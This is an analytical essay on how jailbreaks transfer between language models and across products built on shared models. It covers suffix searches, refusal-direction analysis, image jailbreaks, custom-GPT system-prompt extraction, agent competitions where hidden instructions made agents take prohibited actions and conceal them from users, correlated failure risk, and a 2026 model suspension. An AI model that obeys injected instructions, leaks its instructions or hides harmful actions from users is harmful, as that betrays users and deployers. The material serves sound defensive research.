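To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and recorded their activations at the end of each instruction, four fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_f$ is the set of all such links between instructions in model $f$, the similarity of two models is the share of links that they have in common:

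$$m(f,f')=\frac{|G_f\cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f\cup G_{f'}|}$$

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity is 0.33, because each instruction has 150 different neighbours across the two models. If neighbours were chosen at random, the similarity would be about 0.005. The measure works for models of different sizes because it depends only on which instructions lie close together.

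For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would succeed on the other (the target). They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

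Averaging the two directions of transfer left 190 pairs of models. In Angell and colleagues' plot, similarity runs from about 0.15 to 0.6 and AUROC from about 0.4 to 0.9. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and three of them are Llama models with 70 billion weights.

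The paper's main text gives no correlation coefficient, and Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose in a talk about the work. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, but they were the 20 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be almost 1.

Similarity might also be a by-product of whatever makes jailbreaks transfer. Models from the same family tended to be more similar, and Angell pointed out that they may have learned from the same data or from one another. An audience member offered a counterexample, a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would have nearly the same activations on harmless instructions but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that such cases could exist, but argued that they made it more impressive to find a correlation using only harmless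 instructions. Meade and colleagues had already found a similar case, in which suffixes from models that shared Llama2-7B-Chat's pretrained weights almost never worked on that model.

### Making one model more like another

A correlation between model similarity and transfer can't show whether similarity causes transfer or whether something else, such as shared training data, causes both. An experiment can help separate these explanations by making two models more similar and measuring how transfer changes. If similarity doesn't cause transfer, transfer should stay the same. However, if the intervention also changes the models in other ways, those changes could affect the result.

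Angell and colleagues used distillation, training a "student" model once on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that the training would not weaken its tendency to refuse. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request. The set-up resembles the relationship between Vicuna and ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues had suggested as a reason why their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5.

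There were three pairs, each from two different families:

| Student, used as the source | Teacher, used as the target |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-27B |

For the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is roughly equivalent to going from 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100 for each instruction. For the other pairs, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because Meta had already trained them on much the same data.

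Angell and colleagues first measured transfer with the existing 10,329 prompts. They took the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs, at every threshold they tried for a strong prompt, from 0.5 to 0.9. The gains were small for the two smaller pairs. Scores for the smallest pair were already about 0.9 or higher, which left little room for improvement. Scores for the largest pair were between about 0.5 and 0.8.

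They then searched for new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes found after distillation worked better on the teacher in every comparison. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, nearly 50% for the middle one and larger for the biggest. But these are relative gains on low scores, and the plotted averages reach only about 0.2 out of 1 for the middle pair and 0.1 for the largest. Distillation made the students more useful for finding attacks on their teachers, but most suffixes that worked on a distilled student still failed on the two larger teachers.

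For the existing prompts, average success on the teacher could rise after distillation simply because prompts that failed on the teacher stopped working well on the student and were no longer counted. The teacher and the prompts stayed the same, so each prompt should have worked on the teacher about as well as before.

That seems to have happened with a role-play jailbreak known as AIM. Before distillation, its average strength was nearly 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B mostly resisted it. Angell reported that the Qwen student also became much more resistant after distillation from Llama. Dropping the AIM prompts from the list would have raised the average transfer score even if no prompt had become more effective against Llama.

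An attacker still benefits if a student's failures match the teacher's more closely. But transfer to the teacher could also rise if the student had become harder to jailbreak, because the prompts that still worked on it would tend to be strong against many models. Testing those prompts on an unrelated model would help, because if transfer to that model rose as much, greater similarity to the teacher couldn't explain the rise. The same control would be useful for the new suffixes, which the researchers also selected by their strength on the student.

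Changes in transfer didn't closely track changes in similarity during training, either. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while a model's answer depends on all its layers. In 2025, they called the effect of similarity on transfer causal. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they call it systematic, which is closer to what the experiment supports.

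### Movement along and across the refusal direction

Similarity between two models doesn't explain what a successful jailbreak does inside either of them. One explanation involves the refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less, while adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

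Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average $(5,2)$ for harmful requests and $(1,2)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(4,0)$, so the refusal direction points along the horizontal axis. Scaling it to length one gives $v=(1,0)$.

Now take a harmful request whose activations are $a=(5,3)$, and suppose that a suffix moves them to $a'=(2,7)$. The movement has two parts:

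$$\text{push}=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v=5-2=3,\qquad \text{orthogonal shift}=|7-3|=4$$

The push is how far the suffix moves the activations back along the refusal direction, towards where harmless requests lie. The orthogonal shift is how far it moves them at right angles to that direction. A suffix that moved the activations to $(2,3)$ would have the same push but no orthogonal shift, and one that moved them to $(5,7)$ would have the same orthogonal shift but no push. If refusal depended only on the horizontal position, the suffix with no push would not affect refusal.

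*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tests how much each kind of movement matters. The researchers ran suffix searches for 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the push, the orthogonal shift and how strongly the request aligned with the refusal direction without a suffix.

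The table shows the factor by which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change when one of these quantities rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. A factor above 1 means success becomes more likely. The factors come from the study's published coefficients.

| Suffixes found on and tried on | Push | Orthogonal shift | Request's initial alignment with refusal |
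|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | No clear effect |
| Found on Llama-3.2-1B, tried on Qwen2.5-3B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.28 |

A larger push made success more likely in every row of the table. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and on Vicuna and Llama2-7B-Chat a larger shift made success less likely. When the researchers considered the orthogonal shift alone, larger shifts went with more success on all four models, probably because suffixes that produce a large push also tend to produce a large orthogonal shift. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one worked on the other.

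Only the last row concerns transfer between models. The other four rows describe suffixes that work across requests on one model, which makes them more universal but not more transferable. The researchers also tried suffixes from Qwen2.5-3B on Llama-3.2-1B, but too few worked for the analysis to show significant effects.

Similarity alone can't explain why suffixes from the Llama model worked much better on the Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama, because two models are equally similar whichever of them is the source. Qwen2.5-3B was the easier of the two to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough to overcome the more resistant Llama model may have been more than strong enough for Qwen. Angell and colleagues averaged over both directions, which would have hidden such differences.

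The study also tried to use these findings to change the success rate. Rewording requests so that they aligned less with the refusal direction helped a little, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewarding the suffix search for a larger push raised successes on Llama 3.2 from 552 to 855 in 40,000 attempts at the best of six settings, which is still only about 2%. Push distinguishes successful suffixes from unsuccessful ones quite well, but rewarding larger pushes in a search is far from a reliable way to produce attacks. Tan and colleagues' most accurate probes were similarly of little use in an attack.

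Different kinds of jailbreak may also work in a similar way inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from the activations produced by one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. Even if these classes share a mechanism in one model, the same text may not trigger it in another.

### Images that rarely work on a second model

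Attackers can optimise images more freely than text, which makes images a useful comparison. A vision-language model accepts both, and typically consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network called a connector that turns the encoder's output into something the language model can process.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models. They altered images until the attacked model gave harmful answers to a wide range of requests. This always worked, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

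Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting images jailbroke all eight. However, the images did not transfer to any model outside the group.

The researchers found transfer only between models that were almost copies of one another. The table gives approximate scores from Claude 3 Opus, which rated how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attacked model itself scored 87.5%.

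| Target | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, some extra training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| The attacked model itself, after two more passes through its data | 30% | 40% |
| Same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | – | No transfer |

The second row is from a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. Schaeffer and colleagues developed an attack image on a checkpoint saved after one pass through the training data and tried it on later ones. It worked best on checkpoints saved a quarter or half pass later, less well one pass later and hardly at all two passes later, even though the additional training wasn't designed to protect the model.

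The last row is harder to explain. Two-stage training adjusts the connector alone before training it together with the language model, and this stopped transfer completely. Images developed on eight near-copies at once reached almost the highest possible score on most targets of this kind, but still failed on the two-stage model. The researchers say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so a deployer can't use their results to predict how much extra training would prevent transfer.

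A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), suggests that transfer depends on whether an attack changes a model's input or its internal values. Two networks can give identical outputs while using different internal values. For example, one network might store a number and return it, while another stores the number with its sign reversed and reverses it again before returning it. Adding 1 to the input raises both outputs by 1, but adding 1 to the stored value raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

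The follow-up's experiments are consistent with this. Attacks on language models' internal representations jailbroke the models researchers developed them on but did not transfer to others. In vision-language models, such attacks could transfer if the models' representations were sufficiently aligned after the connector. A later abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that an image attack is in effect an attack on internal representations, because each model has its own connector, whereas text enters through a shared tokenizer.

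Text is only loosely a shared input, since developers often use different tokenizers, and the adversarial suffixes that failed to transfer in Meade and colleagues' tests were also text. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why image attacks transfer so badly than why some text attacks transfer and others don't.

### Shared data and individual quirks

For text, Hu and colleagues distinguish between data-specific and model-specific prompts. Suppose that $\tilde q(x)$ measures how likely a prompt $x$ is as the lead-in to harmful content in human language as a whole, and that $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ is the corresponding quantity for a model with weights $\theta$. A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so their models should come to similar estimates:

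$$\tilde p_{\theta_i}(x)\approx\tilde q(x)\quad\text{for each model }i$$

Ordinary rewordings are the standard example of attacks that transfer. A model may refuse a request wrapped in an elaborate attack string but answer the same request in the past tense or in a less widely used language, because its refusal training didn't cover that wording. Other developers' training may well have missed it too, so the same rewording could work on their models.

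A model-specific prompt has a low $\tilde q(x)$ but a high $\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)$ on one model. Human text contains almost nothing like a meaningless suffix, so training does little to determine how a model responds to one. A search can find a string that one model happens to respond to badly, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of a rival model. Hu and colleagues expect $\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)\gg\tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)$ for such prompts.

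They don't discuss lineage, but their distinction has an implication for it. A fine-tune has weights $\theta_1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change made by further training. If $\delta$ is small, the fine-tune should respond to most inputs much as its parent does, including strange ones:

$$\tilde p_{\theta_1+\delta}(x)\approx\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)$$

Jailbreak prompts that exploit patterns in training data shared across models should work on both rivals and fine-tunes. Prompts that exploit one model's weights should work mainly on models descended from it, and become less effective as further training changes those weights.

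The prediction is hard to test strictly because nobody can calculate $\tilde q(x)$ for the whole of human language. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as whether a prompt reads naturally. This substitute is imperfect because a harmful request written as a poem is readable but presumably rare. The test also risks being circular if researchers classify a prompt as model-specific only because it failed to transfer.

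Results for readable prompts mostly fit this explanation. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. Part of this difference may arise simply because the second model can't decode the disguised prompt, which has little to do with how well it refuses. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker removed all the vowels from a request, and the model misunderstood it and gave harmless advice.

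The image experiments fit the part about descendants. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between models with a common starting point, and that transfer faded with further training. Their two-stage model shows that a common starting point isn't always sufficient. The connector may be the reason, because an optimised image passes through it and the separate first stage could have changed how it translates images. A text-only fine-tune has no connector, so this exception may matter less for the suffixes that Tan and colleagues found to work best on a parent's own fine-tunes.

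Other results don't fit so well. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B, although a different company trained it and the strings were mostly nonsense. In the distillation experiment, suffixes became more effective against the teacher, even though the student had never shared its weights. A weakness can apparently pass between models through their answers, and a poorly defended model may be vulnerable to a string developed on an unrelated one. It seems better to treat the two kinds of prompt as ends of a range, and the target's resistance as a separate factor.

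Hu and colleagues' transfer test from Llama3-8B nearly tests both halves of the prediction. Three of its targets (Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) came from other lineages, but the only descendants of Llama3-8B were two models retrained to resist attacks, and a failed attack on those is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tunes. Adding a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on, say, customer-service conversations would make the test much more informative. If the prediction is right, suffixes should work far more often on that model than on the three unrelated ones, while the success rates of natural-language prompts should differ much less.

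## Many products on one hosted model

If two products call the same hosted model, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot may have done in the case CERT/CC's note describes, only what each deployer adds around the model can make one safer than the other. Some of those additions also make a successful attack much more harmful.

### What a deployer can add

Filters on requests and answers can stop a jailbreak that the model would not refuse. Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from the model 60% of the time, and the filter on its answers misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two failures are unrelated, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. But they may well be related, because a disguise that gets past the model can also get past the filter.

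Restricting a product to a narrow task helps most when software enforces the restriction. A deployer can write in the system prompt that the assistant discusses only recipes, but a jailbreak that overcomes the model's training may overcome that instruction too. If the software instead accepts only one of five fixed labels from the model, a jailbreak can still cause a wrong label, but the user can't get instructions for building a weapon. Similarly, an agent without a payment tool can't send money even if it is jailbroken.

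Two products with the same weights and the same attack success rate can carry very different risks, because a successful attack does more harm when the product has access to private data, has powerful tools or can act without approval. A jailbroken recipe assistant produces text that the attacker might have found elsewhere, while a jailbroken assistant that reads a company's email and sends messages in its name can harm people who have never used it.

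### Seventeen consumer products

Most of the experiments so far tested bare models. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports tests of finished products, with results as of November 2024. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and services and promotes them in the article, so the company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

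The team expected products to have strong safeguards beyond those of their base models. They chose 17 chat and writing products from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most popular AI websites, then tried eight tactics for each of eight goals. Each tactic had five prompts, and the team sent each prompt to each product five times, for a total of 3,400 attempts per goal. They entered and checked them all by hand.

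The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over products and tactics.

| Goal | Six single-message tactics | Two conversation tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 28.3 | 54.6 |
| Criminal activity | 20.7 | 39.5 |
| Self-harm, hateful content, weapons | 20.7–28.3 | 39.5–54.6 |
| The product's system prompt | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| The model's training data | 0.4 | 0 |
| Personal data | 0 | 0 |

Unit 42 jailbroke all 17 products, most of them with several tactics. It concluded that conversations generally work better than single messages for getting harmful content, but this depends on which tactics are averaged. Storytelling and role-play, both single-message tactics, succeeded 52% to 74% and 48% to 70% of the time, respectively, depending on the goal. Both did better than the two conversation tactics, which averaged 43% and 46% on harmful content. The other four single-message tactics lowered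 the single-message average. One of them, the old DAN persona, by then worked less than 10% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the products' safeguards helped, because Unit 42 didn't send the same prompts to the underlying models for comparison. Unit 42 also withheld the products' names, so readers can't tell which of the 17 share a model.

In earlier research, Unit 42 found that strong content filters cut the success rate of one conversation tactic, Bad Likert Judge, by an average of 89.2 percentage points, so it must have worked at least 89.2% of the time on average without them. On the 17 products, it worked 45.9% of the time for harmful content. The products may have had weaker filters, their models may have been better at refusing, or the two tests may have counted successes differently. The 89.2-point drop is still the best sign here that a deployer can block many jailbreaks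 without changing the model, but Unit 42's parent company sells security products, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

### More than 200 custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make by writing instructions, uploading files and switching on tools. They are close to a natural experiment on many products built on one provider's model. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 of them, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by others, in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*.

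These tests measured prompt injection, not jailbreaks for harmful content. The attacker typed a message designed to make the product disclose its maker's instructions or uploaded files. The results therefore don't show how often these products would answer harmful requests.

The researchers got the instructions from 210 of the 216 products (97.2%) within three attempts each. They also got the files in all 24 cases they tested. The prompts were simple, and the researchers chose between them mainly by whether the product had files and could run code. Some products revealed their instructions despite written orders from their makers not to.

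Products that could run code were more likely to reveal their instructions. The six products whose instructions stayed secret were all among the 96 that couldn't run code. In another test, four of the researchers, all experienced attackers, had ten attempts each against a popular defensive instruction. All four extracted the system prompt when the product could run code, but only one did when it couldn't. All four also extracted an uploaded file protected by a similar instruction, with or without code.

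A year later, Unit 42's best tactic for extracting system prompts worked in 9.9% of attempts. Scoring explains part of the gap, because Yu and colleagues counted a success if any of three attempts worked. But at a 9.9% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would work only about 27% of the time. The rest of the difference could come from newer models, better-protected products or prompts that suited the custom GPTs better.

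*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tests custom GPTs and eight of OpenAI's own models with the same jailbreak prompts, a comparison missing from Unit 42's test. The researchers argue that customisation can weaken a model's built-in defences. If so, a product can be less safe than the model it runs on, even with the same weights, perhaps because its instructions tell the model to stay in a role or be as obliging as possible.

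### Attacks replayed on other agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, including a medical clerk with access to patient records and a shopping assistant. Each job had its own instructions and rules, and often tools, so the set-up was more like a collection of products than a bare chatbot.

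Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested. The table gives the percentage of user sessions in which an attack succeeded, separately for attackers who talked to the agent directly and those who hid instructions in material it read.

| Violation | Direct | Hidden in outside material |
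|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential data | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All violations | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Hidden instructions were almost nine times as likely as direct ones to cause prohibited actions. The two rates may come from different mixes of jobs, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, an agent seems particularly risky when it both reads outside material and has the authority to act.

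The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models transferred best. Models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The organisers warn that different systems could fail together.

One attack template, in which the attacker changes only the harmful task, caused violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each percentage describes one model running with many different instructions and tools, which makes this the most relevant result for deployers that share a hosted model. The organisers presented the template as an example of an unusually general attack, so most attacks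 would spread less widely. Even this template failed on about two fifths of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where it did best.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a successor competition with 13 models and a stricter test. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and left any sign of it out of its reply to the user. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

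The same model could be more vulnerable in one job than in another. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable when it operated a computer through screenshots (16.2%) as when it called tools directly (8.9%).

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These transfer rates may be inflated because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others.

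Some attacks that had beaten a model failed when the researchers replayed them on that model in the same scenario. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, but well short of 100%. An attack can therefore succeed on one product and fail on an identical one by chance, although the attacker can try again.

Both competitions used simulated jobs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer Gray Swan contest, a three-week bug bounty on the agent software that companies use. Its results could better show how much protection finished products add.

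### Twenty failures on average, or a hundred at once

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of compromising each of 100 products in a given month. The expected number of compromised products is 20, whether or not they share a model. But sharing a model changes how far the number in any one month is likely to be from 20.

Let $n$ be the number of products, $p$ the chance that an attacker compromises each one, and $r$ the correlation between any two products' failures. The variance of the number compromised, $X$, is the sum of each product's own variance, $p(1-p)$, and a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs:

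$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=np(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

If the products fail independently, $r=0$, the variance is $100\times0.2\times0.8=16$ and the standard deviation is 4, so most months have between 12 and 28 failures. If the products always fail together, $r=1$, the variance is 1,600 and the standard deviation is 40. An attacker then compromises all 100 products in one month out of five, on average, and none in the other months.

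Real products probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in one month out of five, somebody publishes a jailbreak for the shared model, and it works on each product with a 60% chance, close to the template's 58% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the other months, each product has a 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The overall chance is still $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1=0.2$, and the expected number is still 20. The correlation is the variance of the monthly chance divided by $p(1-p)$:

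$$r=\frac{0.2\,(0.6-0.2)^2+0.8\,(0.1-0.2)^2}{0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.04}{0.16}=0.25$$

The variance is then $16\times(1+99\times0.25)=412$, which gives a standard deviation of about 20.

| Failures | Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance of 40 or more in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 | About 4 in a million |
| Partly shared | 0.25 | 20 | About 20% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 40 | 20% |

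A month with at least 40 failures is about as likely in the partly shared case as in the fully shared one. In a bad month, the deployers' own safeguards protect around 40 products, but 60 still fail together.

This risk doesn't average out as more products are added. If 10,000 products failed independently, the share that failed would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. If their failures had a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation would be about 20 points, and adding more products would barely reduce it.

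A safeguard can reduce each product's chance of failure, the correlation between failures across products, or both. If all 100 deployers buy the same filter, each product may become safer, but a prompt that gets past the filter in one product will probably get past it in the others. Using different filters, tools and permissions makes simultaneous failures less likely, but it can't help much if the model itself becomes unavailable, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026.

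### The comparison with monoculture

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, so one disease can destroy all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They note that computer security researchers have long used the farming analogy, but they argue that a monoculture can do harm even without an event like a disease.

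In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person in turn from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two hires together would be better if both firms made their own rankings. This is because the firm that hires second always gets the second name on a shared ranking, but if it makes its own ranking it often gets its first choice, who is on average a better candidate.

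The theorem is about hiring, which differs greatly from jailbreaking, so it doesn't show that shared base models are harmful. But deployers face a similar incentive. A company choosing the best model for its own product has little reason to consider that the product's failures will coincide with those of other products built on it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a way to measure such coincidences. They divide the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent:

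$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all systems fail})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails})\times\cdots\times\Pr(\text{system }k\text{ fails})}$$

The same ratio, $H$, applies to a company that keeps a second product as a backup. If failures are independent, both products fail in 4% of months, so $H=1$. Both fail in 8% of months in the partly shared case ($H=2$) and in 20% in the fully shared case ($H=5$). A backup on the same model may protect the company much less than it appears to.

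Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made this more likely, but sharing a base model had mixed results. Systems that trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged base model failed together more than systems that fine-tuned the base model. This suggests that products on one hosted model, whose weights nobody changes, may be especially prone to failing together. However, the failures in these experiments were ordinary classification errors, and nobody was searching for inputs that would cause them.

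More recent work questions how harmful monocultures are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine several independent ones. In its simulations, firms that all used such a combination made better hires than firms that each used a different algorithm.

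A similar objection applies to base models, because variety isn't worth having if it means using weaker ones. If all 100 products moved to a better-defended model with a 5% chance of a failure that compromised all of them, the expected number of compromised products would fall from 20 to 5. The standard deviation would be about 22, still far higher than if the products failed independently. Whether the move is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for 100 products to fail at once than over several months. The difference could be large if simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who have to respond or leave customers with no working alternative.

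Using several models wouldn't make failures fully independent either. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked at least about half the time on most other models. A mix of models protects best against attackers who have found a flaw in only one of the weaker models.

### How concentrated the lineages are

Hugging Face records give some idea of how many models share an ancestor. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the fine-tunes and other adaptations that named one of them as a parent. Alibaba's Qwen models were the parents of 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share for Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

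If 69% of new derivatives come from Qwen models, the chance that two chosen at random both do is $0.69^2$, or about 48%. The chance that they have the same parent is lower, because the Qwen family includes many models, 66 of them in Qwen3 alone. Most of the injections that Hofer and colleagues moved from one Qwen3 model to another failed.

Laufer and colleagues count lineages more strictly, treating different sizes of a model as separate base models unless their developers record a link. Their data contain 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. Each fine-tune therefore has roughly 1,250 siblings on average, a number this high because a few parents have thousands of fine-tunes. The data cover models of every kind, many of which may have no users.

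Some weaknesses could also pass through an intermediate model. Longpre and colleagues attribute 7% of downloads to models that developers derived in at least two rounds, so a deployer that knows its model's immediate parent may still not know where its refusal behavior came from.

Popularity among developers is also a poor guide to how much a model is used. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. At about the same time, Qwen dominated new derivatives. The OpenRouter data include only the ten most used open models each month, and they measure how much text the models processed, not how many products depended on them.

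Neither set of records covers products built on closed models. For those, the closest thing to a list of exposed products is the provider's customer records.

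## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. It was complying with a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak. An outage like this can reveal some of a provider's customers, because deployers have to tell their own users why something has stopped working.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

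Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the company's fullest account of the episode. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, against dangerous hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

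A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give its user something close to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people.

Most jailbreaks would fall well short of that. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak might get answers only within that margin, or it might unlock one harmful task or a range of them. Much of the later dispute was about which of these the reported jailbreak had done.

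### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models through its Bedrock cloud service. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to warn that people could jailbreak the two models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

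Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and cited only a national security threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

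The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

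Mayer Brown found little precedent for the order. The department had long held that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from every country. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

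### Who lost access

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, and instead got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Twenty-six minutes later, APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, told its customers that it was pausing Fable 5 because Amazon's cloud service had done so.

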